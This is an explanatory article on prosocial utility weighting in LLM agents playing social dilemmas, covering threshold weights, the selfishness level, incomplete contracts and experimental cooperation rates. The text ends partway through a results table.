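# Prosocial utility weighting in LLM agents playing social dilemmas

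## The games and the weighted utility

Prosocial utility weighting gives an artificial agent a preference that counts other players' payoffs as well as its own. In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) reads a description of a situation and replies with the action it chooses. Researchers study the effect of this preference in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. This matters in practice because companies now let LLM agents negotiate, share resources and maintain common software with little supervision. An agent that cares about the others may lead a group to cooperate, but it may also end up with less than a partner that cares only about itself.

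The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two LLM agents, A and B, play a single round. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice, and then both receive points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

These points are the payoffs, and their sum over all players is the welfare. Cooperation is the action that raises welfare whatever the other player does. It raises welfare from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. Defection is the action that gives the player a higher payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and if B defects, A gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives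 A a higher payoff whatever B does. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B. Two players who consider only their own points therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players defect, one that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player that switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5.

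An LLM agent usually receives this payoff table as a story. In one scenario from Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, the model is the chief people officer of a retail company and must either "engage" or "impose" when planning for AI, while a rival chain makes the same choice. The prompt lists the points: 5 if both engage, 0 if both impose, 9 for imposing on a rival that engages, and −5 for engaging with a rival that imposes. These points are only text in the prompt. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, remark that LLMs have no natural counterpart to the reward of a reinforcement learning agent. How much the points influence the model depends on its training and on the rest of the prompt.

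Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change which action dominates. Apt and Schäfer proved that it also does not change how much concern for others is needed to make cooperation an equilibrium. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents play the game in the table above with all payoffs doubled, and then with those doubled payoffs multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. Cooperation still varied with the stakes, so a utility function is at best an approximate description of what such an agent does.

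### The public goods game

With more than two players, the usual test is the public goods game. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and contributes some amount c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all players share it equally, including those who gave nothing. Player i's payoff is

payoff of i = e − c_i + (r/N) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)

where r is greater than 1 and smaller than N. A player who puts in one token gives up 1 and gets r/N back, which is less than 1. The group as a whole gets r for it, which is more than 1. Contributing nothing is therefore dominant, while full contribution by everyone maximises welfare.

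*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with seven LLM agents, 20 tokens each per round and a factor of 1.6. Its agents also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay for punishments and rewards, but the sums here leave that out and put all seven in one pool. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with about 47 tokens and the other six with about 27 each, which is less than they would get under full cooperation but more than if nobody had contributed.

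The ratio r/N is the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor, and it varies widely between experiments. Huynh and colleagues used groups of three in which each agent either contributes 10 points or keeps them. When r is 2.9, a contributor gets back 9.67 of its 10 points and loses a third of a point. When r is 1.1, it loses 6.33 points. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents play with r/N at 0.3, and each agent's earnings from one round become its endowment for the next, so an agent that free-rides early has a larger endowment later. Cooperation rates are hard to interpret without these numbers.

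### One round or many

Both games come in a one-shot and a repeated form. The difference matters because players in a repeated game can respond to each other's earlier choices, whereas a choice in a one-shot game has no consequences beyond the payoffs.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against this opponent, an agent that always defects scores 14 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. An agent that always cooperates scores 30. The best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which scores 32. So even an agent with no concern for its opponent has good reason to cooperate in nine of the ten rounds.

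The opponent cannot retaliate after the tenth and final round. If both players foresee this, they have no strategic reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Researchers therefore have to state whether the agents know when the game ends. Huynh and colleagues fixed the length at ten rounds and saw a drift towards defection near the end. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* includes both certain and uncertain horizons.

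### A weight on the others' payoffs

A prosocial agent in the sense used here maximises a utility that adds the others' payoffs to its own:

utility = own payoff + w × (sum of the other players' payoffs)

The prosocial weight w is how much an agent values one point for another player relative to one point for itself. A selfish agent has w = 0, while an agent with w = 1 counts everyone equally and so maximises welfare. The weight changes how the agent ranks outcomes but leaves the payoffs unchanged.

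Suppose A has a weight of 1/3 and expects B to cooperate. Cooperating is now worth 3 + 1 = 4 to A, and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5. The weight has halved the advantage of defecting, from 2 to 1. The threshold weight, the value of w above which cooperating is worth more than defecting, depends on the game. The formula also assumes that a point for B is worth the same to A however B behaves and however unequal the result. In this it differs from inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs.

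Authors write the same preference in at least four ways. Huang and colleagues, following Apt and Schäfer, use own payoff plus lambda times welfare. Welfare already includes the agent's own payoff, so a point for oneself counts 1 + lambda and a point for someone else counts lambda. Dividing by 1 + lambda leaves the agent's choices unchanged and gives w = lambda / (1 + lambda). Another form splits a total weight of 1 between self and others, with 1 − a on one's own payoff and a on the others', so w = a / (1 − a). Psychologists express the weight as an angle, the social value orientation (SVO). w is the tangent of this angle when one's own payoff is on the horizontal axis and the other person's is on the vertical.

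| Notation | What the agent maximises | Selfish | One-third weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | own + w × others | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| lambda | own + lambda × welfare | 0 | 1/2 | infinite |
| a | (1 − a) × own + a × others | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| SVO angle | cos(angle) × own + sin(angle) × other | 0° | about 18° | 45° |

Apt and Schäfer proved that the lambda and a forms give the same equilibria after conversion, for values of a up to 1/2. The limit is 1/2 because no lambda makes an agent weight others' payoffs more than its own. Huang and colleagues describe their prosocial agents as having an infinite lambda, which means w = 1, or equal weight on their own and others' payoffs. An agent that cares more for others than for itself needs an a above 1/2 or an angle above 45 degrees.

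Two variants are easy to misread. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) puts a weight of 1 − alpha on the agent's own payoff and alpha on total welfare. Total welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so that payoff has a total weight of 1 and alpha equals w. An alpha of 1/3 therefore corresponds to an a of 1/4 in the table. For groups, Slumbers and colleagues weigh the agent's own reward against the average of the others' rewards, so in their five-player game an angle of 45 degrees gives each of the four others 1/4 the weight of the agent's own reward.

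### From Edgeworth to LLM agents

The idea is much older than game theory. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth considered, in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics*, two bargainers who feel some sympathy for each other. Each maximises its own utility plus a coefficient times the other's. As the coefficients grow, the range of possible settlements narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Edgeworth's coefficient is the same as w, and economists still use it under the name "coefficient of effective sympathy". In *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition*, for instance, it is the weight one firm places on another's profit when they have common shareholders.

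Psychologists turned the weight into something one can measure in a person. The current standard comes from Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. Their Slider Measure has six main items, each a line of possible divisions of money between the participant and someone else. On one item, for example, the participant keeps any amount x between 50 and 100 and the other person gets 150 − x. The score is an angle:

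SVO = arctan[(mean amount for the other − 50) / (mean amount for oneself − 50)]

Murphy and colleagues call people with angles above 57.15 degrees altruists, those between 22.45 and 57.15 prosocials, those between −12.04 and 22.45 individualists, and those below −12.04 competitive. In their sample, about 59 per cent were prosocial and 35 per cent individualist. Test and retest angles correlated at 0.915. Among 100 other participants who went on to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the angle correlated with cooperation at only 0.239, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

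The Slider score is only a rough guide to w. The six lines join four points, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum always picks one end of a line, so quite different weights can produce identical answers. On these items, any weight above 0 and below roughly 0.41 gives a score of 7.8 degrees. An agent with w = 1/3 would therefore score 7.8 degrees, although its angle by the formula is 18 degrees. The categories are still fairly reliable (both angles fall under "individualist").

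Researchers working on artificial agents first used the weighted sum as a training signal. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, built on it, adding a fairness term, to train small neural networks that gather apples in a grid world. With LLMs, researchers could state the preference in words. Slumbers and colleagues described the SVO measure in the prompt and assigned each of five players an angle, from −15 to 60 degrees. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the Slider Measure to the models themselves. It offers nine options per item, records the probability that the model picks each one, and computes a distribution of angles from these probabilities.

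### Caring, reciprocating and obeying

Cooperation alone does not show that an agent has a prosocial weight, because cooperating can also raise the agent's own payoff in the long run, as in the tit-for-tat example. The cleanest way to exclude this explanation is to play the game only once, as Huang and colleagues did with their prisoner's dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly excluded it. Their game lasts 15 rounds, but they reshuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could punish a particular player for past actions, though it could still respond to how the group had behaved.

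Obedience is harder to rule out, because LLMs are designed to follow instructions, but changing the payoffs can help distinguish it from concern for others. The agent with w = 1/3 that expects its partner to cooperate defects when the reward for defecting is 5. If that reward is lowered to 3.5, the agent switches to cooperating, which is still worth 4 to it. A selfish agent defects in both versions, and an agent instructed to cooperate cooperates in both. Identifying concern for others therefore requires observing how choices change with the costs and benefits, which takes more than one set of payoffs.

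A prompt can also prescribe a goal and leave the action open, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent is choosing to cooperate or following an instruction. In a fishing game, Huang and colleagues told the prosocial agents to maximise the group's catch, adding that an agent which catches 10 fish while the others catch 40 receives 50 as its reward. A selfish agent that believed this prompt would behave the same way, since its own reward is now the group's total. Good results with such a prompt are evidence that a model can pursue the common good on request, but weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left goals out of their prompts and gave only the rules and the history, so cooperation cannot be obedience to a stated goal, though it may still be self-interest because the game lasts 15 rounds.

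There are three main ways to give a model a prosocial weight. A prompt states the preference in words and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters over many games to increase a reward, here the weighted sum of the model's own payoff and the others' payoffs. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the model imitates examples of choices an agent with the desired utility would make. It works just as well for other utilities, such as that of *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

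## How much weight on others makes cooperation the best choice

A prosocial weight changes what an agent does only if it is large enough for the game at hand. The agent cooperates when w times the others' gain from its cooperation at least covers its own loss, so the threshold weight is a ratio:

threshold weight = cost of cooperating to the agent / total gain to the others

At exactly this weight, the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Both quantities come from the payoffs, but they can also depend on what the other players do, so a game can have more than one threshold.

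### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs. T (temptation) is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate, P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate. If it cooperates too, both players get R. If it defects, it gets T and the partner gets S. Cooperating is at least as good when

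R + wR ≥ T + wS, which means w ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

If the agent expects its partner to defect, cooperating gives it S and the partner T, while defecting gives both of them P. The condition is then

S + wT ≥ P + wP, which means w ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

Three sets of payoffs, written in the order T, R, P, S, give quite different results:

| Payoffs | Partner's choice | Cost to the agent | Gain to the partner | Threshold weight |
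|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | cooperates | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | defects | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | defects | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 9, 5, 0, −5 | cooperates | 4 | 10 | 2/5 |
| 9, 5, 0, −5 | defects | 5 | 9 | 5/9 |

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator always gives up 1 point and gives its partner 3 more, so there is only one threshold. Raising T from 4 to 5 produces the table from the previous section and moves the thresholds far apart. In that game, an agent with a weight of 0.5 defects if its partner cooperates, because defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. It cooperates if its partner defects, because cooperating is worth 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

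This follows from the payoffs, although it looks perverse. The agent gives up 2 points to help a cooperator gain 3, but only 1 point to help a defector gain 4. An agent that gives some weight to its partner's payoff therefore has more reason to help a defector.

Two agents with a weight of 0.5 do not reach stable cooperation with each other either. Each prefers to do the opposite of what the other does, so if neither randomises, the only equilibria are the two outcomes in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. The same is true for any weight between 1/4 and 2/3. A defector can exploit an agent with such a weight, and mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium between two such agents.

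In a one-shot game the agent has to guess what its partner will do. If it expects cooperation with probability p, its expected cost in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game is 1 + p and its partner's expected gain is 4 − p, so the threshold is (1 + p) / (4 − p). An agent with a weight of 0.5 cooperates as long as p is at most 2/3, which means that more trust in the partner can make it less cooperative. At p = 1/2 the general formula is

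(T − R + P − S) / (T + R − P − S)

which is 3/7 here. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) contains the same expression, derived for an equilibrium in which both players randomise and each cooperates just often enough to leave the other indifferent. In that equilibrium, a player cooperates half the time when its opponent's altruism equals this value. If T − R is at least as large as P − S, a more altruistic opponent makes cooperation more attractive, and if it is smaller, less attractive. The result assumes that each player knows exactly how altruistic the other is.

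The same comparison determines which threshold is higher. When T − R is larger than P − S, cooperating with a cooperator takes more concern than cooperating with a defector. In the retail scenario of Huang and colleagues, T, R, P and S are 9, 5, 0 and −5, so cooperating with a defector takes more concern. An agent with a weight of 0.5 cooperates with a rival that engages (7.5 against 6.5) and defects on a rival that imposes (0 against −0.5). Its preference is the same as before, but the different payoffs make it behave like a conditional cooperator.

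The same complication arises in kin selection, where genetic relatedness plays a role similar to w. Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* points out that with payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 the effects of two altruists do not add up, so the relatedness that altruism requires varies with how many others cooperate. Relatedness is not interchangeable with w, since relatives also tend to act alike, but in both fields payoffs with T − R = P − S, such as 4, 3, 1, 0, give a single threshold.

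An agent might also value the logarithms of payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses proportional fairness, which adds up these logarithms, so an extra point matters more for a player who has few. The threshold against a cooperator then becomes log(T/R) / log(R/S), which is at most 1 only if T × S is at most R². Logarithms require positive payoffs, so suppose every entry of the 5, 3, 1, 0 table goes up by 1. The ordinary thresholds stay at 2/3 with a cooperator and 1/4 with a defector, while the logarithmic ones are about 0.29 and 0.63. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would now cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. But this depends on the amount added. If every entry goes up by 10 instead, the logarithmic thresholds are about 0.55 and 0.31, so the threshold is again higher with a cooperator.

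### Public goods and the meaning of "the others"

In the public goods game, the cost of contributing does not depend on what the others do. Each token costs its owner 1 − r/N and gives the other N − 1 players r/N each. Contributing is at least as good as keeping the token when

w × (N − 1) × r/N ≥ 1 − r/N, which means w ≥ (N − r) / ((N − 1) × r)

With four players and a factor of 1.6, a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and gives each of the three others 0.4, or 1.2 in total. The threshold weight is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Every token has the same effect on payoffs, so an agent with a weight above 0.5 contributes its whole endowment and an agent with a weight below 0.5 contributes nothing. An LLM agent that consistently contributes half its tokens is therefore not maximising a weighted sum of its own and others' payoffs, unless its weight is exactly 0.5.

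The calculation adds up the gains of the other three players. If the agent weighs its own payoff against the others' average payoff, as Slumbers and colleagues do, the benefit of a token falls from 1.2 to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. In general, the threshold becomes (N − r) / r, which is N − 1 times as high. An agent that values the others' average payoff as much as its own contributes nothing in this game, and would contribute only if r were at least half of N. The instruction "care about the other players half as much as yourself" is therefore ambiguous. If it applies to each player separately, the agent just reaches the threshold, but if it applies to their average, the agent stays far below it.

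A prompt or reward function can also weight the average payoff of the whole group, including the agent itself. Apt and Schäfer give the conversion for a utility that gives weight 1 − beta to the agent's own payoff and beta to that average. In the four-player game, the threshold is a beta of 0.8, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on each of the other players' payoffs or 1.5 on their average.

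The formulas give widely different thresholds for the public goods experiments in the previous section. These thresholds assume a single round with one common pool, which simplifies the games used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*.

| Game | Players | Factor r | Threshold, others' payoffs summed | Threshold, others' payoffs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
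| Worked example | 4 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 7 | 1.6 | 0.56 | 3.38 |
| Huynh and colleagues, high factor | 3 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Huynh and colleagues, low factor | 3 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* | 10 | 3.0 | 0.26 | 2.33 |

In the three-player game with the high factor, almost any concern for others makes cooperation the best choice, so full cooperation there is weak evidence of a strong prosocial preference. With the low factor, cooperation is the best choice only if an agent values the others nearly as much as itself.

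A larger group can raise or lower the threshold, depending on the game. If r stays at 1.6 and the group grows, the threshold rises towards 1/1.6, or 0.625, because the contributor gets back less of its own token. Apt and Schäfer compare this with an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that every other player gains b. The threshold in that game is c / (b × (n − 1)), which falls as the group grows because the same sacrifice helps more players.

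### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is the same threshold expressed in lambda. It is the smallest lambda at which an outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium when all players share that lambda. To find it, they divide what a player gains by leaving the best outcome by the welfare that its departure destroys. They call this ratio the appeal factor, and the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable departure (if there are several best outcomes, they take the one where this maximum is lowest). In the prisoner's dilemmas used here, mutual cooperation has the highest welfare, so the level is

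lambda = (T − R) / (2R − T − S)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1, 0, a defector gains 1 and lowers welfare from 6 to 4, so lambda is 1/2 and w is 1/3, as before. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, the defector gains 2 and lowers welfare from 6 to 5, so lambda is 2 and w is 2/3. In the public goods game, lambda is (1 − r/N) / (r − 1). This equals 1 in the four-player example, so w is again 0.5.

P does not appear in the formula for the prisoner's dilemma because the selfishness level concerns only players whose partners are already cooperating. It does not show how an agent with that weight treats a defector. It also requires only that at least one equilibrium be optimal. In the 9, 5, 0, −5 game the level is 2/3, or a w of 0.4, but two agents with a weight of 0.5 can still get stuck in mutual defection. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal and found that this often gives an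 infinite level, even for a simple coordination game in which the two players have identical interests.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use a stricter test, which requires cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. Their players keep a proportion s of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. In a two-player game, this is equivalent to a weight of (1 − s) / s. For the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, they find that players can keep at most 3/4 of their rewards, which again corresponds to a weight of 1/3. By the same test, the 9, 5, 0, −5 game requires a weight of 5/9, the higher of its two thresholds. The mathematics is the same as for a preference, but the players actually transfer points under a binding contract, so the method also works on players who care only about themselves.

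Willis and colleagues also proved that in a social dilemma with n players, keeping 1/n of one's own payoff is always enough to make cooperation the best choice. This corresponds to w = 1, where everyone maximises welfare, so the threshold on summed payoffs is never above 1. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps, where cooperation can be partial or full and each has its own threshold.

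Some games don't require players to care about everyone. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues constructed, each cooperator gives 3 points to the next player in a circle. If the players must share equally with everyone, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If they share only with the player whose choice affects them, each can keep up to 3/4. A weight of 1/3 on the one player it can help is therefore enough to make cooperation a prosocial agent's best choice.

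Huang and colleagues argue that system designers can compute the minimum prosociality that an interaction requires. They can if they know every action and its payoffs, but leaving out an action can make the computed minimum too low. In an extended version of their games, each player also chooses between high and low effort. Against a partner who cooperates with high effort, a player who switches to low effort gains one unit, and the partner loses one and a half. A player needs a weight of at least 2/3 to have no incentive to switch, whatever the original payoffs were. In the retail scenario, a weight of 0.4 would make engaging an equilibrium, but it would not stop the companies from engaging with low effort.

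In some games no finite lambda makes cooperation the best choice. Apt and Schäfer model a tragedy of the commons in which each player takes a share of a common resource, and the value of every share falls as the total rises. Welfare is highest when the players together take half. A player who then takes slightly more gains a little and reduces welfare by far less, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. The selfishness level is infinite, which means w = 1. A lower weight still raises welfare considerably. With five players, selfish agents take 5/6 of the resource in equilibrium and get 56 per cent of the best possible welfare. With a weight of 0.5 they take 5/8 and get 94 per cent. So although the threshold is a useful summary when agents choose between two actions, it is a poor one when they choose an amount.

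### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish players. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave each of two players 2 points for hunting together and 1 point for foraging, whatever the other did, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. If a lone hunter gets −2, a selfish player hunts only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will too. For a player with w = 1, the required confidence is 37.5 per cent, because it also counts the harm to its partner of being left to hunt alone. The weight makes the player more willing to risk hunting, but foraging is still its best choice if it is sure that its partner will forage.

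Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of simple learning agents on this game and found that one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The prosocial agent hunts more readily, its partner learns that hunting earns more points, and both end up better off. But a single prosocial agent had little influence when five agents all played with one another. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determined the result, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. The prosocial agents' utility in that game included the average of everyone's rewards. If half the utility came from this average, each other player's reward counted only 1/6 as much as the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, because the partner does not benefit from learning to cooperate.

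### What a free-rider gains

The four-player public goods game shows how much a prosocial agent can lose. Each player starts with 20 tokens and either contributes all of them or keeps them, and the factor is 1.6:

| Free-riders | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
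| 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens, and each of the other three loses 8. With one free-rider, the contributors still end with more than the 20 tokens they would have if nobody contributed, but with two they end with less. In general, contributors do better than under universal free-riding only if more than N/r players contribute. This threshold is 2.5 in the example and about 4.4 in the seven-player game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, so contributors in that game would still be better off with two free-riders but not with three.

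Suppose a contributor places a weight of 0.6 on the others' payoffs. If it withdrew its tokens, it would gain 12 and the others would lose a total of 24, which counts as 14.4 in its utility. It therefore prefers to contribute by a margin of 2.4. This margin is the same however many of the others contribute, so telling the agent that the others are selfish would not change its choice. If it is the only contributor, it ends with 8 tokens while the others have 28 each, but contributing is still the best choice by its own standard because its utility includes the free-riders' gains.

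The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem once w is above both thresholds. In ten rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent with a weight of 0.7 that always cooperates gets 0 points from a partner that always defects, and the partner gets 50. If both always defected, each would get 10. Welfare is therefore 50 under exploitation and 20 under mutual defection, so exploitation would look like an improvement if welfare were the only measure reported. Huang and colleagues proved that every player gains from prosociality in a strict social dilemma, but their proof compares a group in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone defects, and does not cover groups that contain both kinds of agent.

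Willis and colleagues note that repeating the game a known number of times does not change the required weight. An agent whose weight is above both thresholds will cooperate in the last round whatever has happened before, so it cannot credibly threaten to punish a defection in the second-to-last round. By backward reasoning, the same is true of every earlier round. A fixed weight above the thresholds therefore makes cooperation unconditional. In a ten-round game, a selfish partner does best by defecting against this agent in every round, whereas against tit-for-tat it does best by cooperating in nine of the ten.

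## Selfish and prosocial prompts in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

A contract can make selfish players cooperate without changing what they care about. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, so a fine of 3 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. Prosocial agents are useful mainly where such contracts fail. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens often, because a contract can only reward or punish what its enforcer can verify. They prove that in these cases selfish agents lose some welfare under any available contract, and that agents with a large enough lambda can recover it. They also tested the idea on LLM agents in one-shot matrix games.

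### What contracts leave out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation that matters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2018) applied the idea to designers and their AI systems, since a reward function usually omits some of what its designer wants. Huang and colleagues apply it to contracts between agents. In their example, two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can oblige both agents to contribute, but if nobody can measure how hard they work, each can put in as little effort as possible.

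The formal version groups together possible states of the world that a contract cannot distinguish. Suppose a project sometimes needs speed and sometimes needs more testing, and no outsider can tell which. The contract has to apply one rule to both situations, which will sometimes be wrong. Huang and colleagues call a group of states an "incontractible cell" if no single set of actions is best in all of them.

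They then make the stronger assumption that, under every contract the designer could write, there is some chance of a state in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium among selfish agents. The main theorem, that selfish agents lose welfare on average, follows almost immediately, because every equilibrium in those states falls short of the highest possible welfare and no equilibrium in the other states can exceed it. The "cooperation gap" is this average loss, calculated from the best equilibrium in each state. It is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any suboptimal outcome.

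The theorem depends mostly on this assumption. Huang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough for it to hold in strict dilemmas, where an agent always scores higher by defecting. The first is that defecting from the best outcome leaves the same evidence as cooperating, so any fine or bonus is the same either way and doesn't affect the agent's choice. The second is that fines are capped too low to offset the gain from defecting. In the opening example, if the largest possible fine were 1 point, a defector would still come out 1 point ahead. The theorem does not apply where the enforcer can verify every relevant action and set fines high enough to deter defection.

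Economists disagree about how much incompleteness matters. Huang and colleagues discuss an objection by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued that a contract written only in terms of payoffs can work equally well if the parties can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that parties can commit not to renegotiate. The claim also depends on which contracts count as available. The May 2026 abstract ruled out a solution by any "realistic" mechanism, but the version for the machine learning conference ICML uses "common" instead.

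Prosocial agents can help because they may know things that the enforcer does not. For example, an agent knows how much effort it is making, and if it cares about its partner's losses, it has a reason to work hard even when nobody can fine it. Huang and colleagues prove that some finite lambda, shared by all players, makes the best outcome an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the agents can identify the best outcome in every state, and that any player who departs from it lowers welfare, or leaves welfare unchanged without gaining anything. Even then, the agents may not reach the best outcome, because there may be other equilibria.

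### A prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort

To create a gap of this kind, Huang and colleagues extended each 2×2 game to a 4×4 game in which a player cooperates or defects with either high or low effort. Contracts can depend on whether a player cooperates but not on effort. The payoffs come from a formula that adjusts the original ones by multiples of (R − P)/6 and, in two cells, by a further (R − P)/12. Applying it to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game and multiplying everything by 6 to remove the fractions gives this table, with A's points first:

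| | B cooperates, high effort | B cooperates, low effort | B defects, high effort | B defects, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates, high effort** | 16, 16 | 13, 18 | −2, 28 | −2, 26 |
| **A cooperates, low effort** | 18, 13 | 12, 12 | −6, 28 | −6, 26 |
| **A defects, high effort** | 28, −2 | 28, −6 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 |
| **A defects, low effort** | 26, −2 | 26, −6 | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Without a contract, defecting with high effort gives A the most points whatever B does. Two selfish players therefore get 4 each, but they would get 16 each if both cooperated with high effort.

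Now suppose an enforced contract turns every defection into cooperation, leaving only the four cells at the top left. If B works hard, A gets 16 for high effort and 18 for low effort. No fine can change this difference, because the enforcer sees two cooperating players in both cases. High effort by both is therefore still not an equilibrium among selfish players.

However, the remaining loss can be very small. If B makes little effort, A does better by working hard (13 points against 12). There are therefore two equilibria in which only one player works hard, and welfare in both is 31, against a maximum of 32. Mutual defection gives a welfare of 8, so the contract can recover 23 of the 24 points that selfish players would otherwise lose. Players may do worse if they fail to coordinate on who works hard. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each works hard a third of the time and welfare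 averages 28.

A prosocial weight of 2/3, the usual threshold for high effort in these games, can recover the last point. In this game, the same weight is also enough without a contract, because when a player switches to high-effort defection, it gains 12 points and its partner loses 18.

The contract fails here only because it cannot refer to results. When both players cooperate, A gets 16, 13, 18 or 12 points depending on their efforts, so anyone who could see A's points could infer how hard each player had worked. In one of the experiment's scenarios, two AI companies decide how strictly to enforce safeguards. Each can see the other's abuse reports and how regulators react, but not the work behind the safeguards. A real contract could refer to such results, which would reveal something about effort, though probably less than the exact points do.

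### How the agents played

The scenarios build on those that Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated for *GT-HarmBench*, a benchmark that presents AI risks as two-player games. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B on 30 scenarios per model, with five repetitions of each. In every game, two copies of the same model played each other once. Huang and colleagues instructed selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's total. Unprompted agents received neither instruction. The experiment covered 2×2 and 4×4 versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt under three contract conditions, for a total of 27,000 games.

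In the first condition, the agents had no contract and could not communicate. In the second, they negotiated an agreement in ordinary language over at most five turns, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the third, they negotiated in the same way, but a separate model translated the agreement into Python code that could override an action, fine a player or transfer points. If the agents did not agree within five turns, they played without a contract. In the 4×4 games, the agents were reminded that effort would stay hidden and that they could not mention it in the contract.

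The score is the percentage of games in which the two agents reached the outcome with the highest welfare. In the 4×4 games this means that both cooperated with high effort:

| Game (4×4) | Contract | Selfish | Unprompted | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
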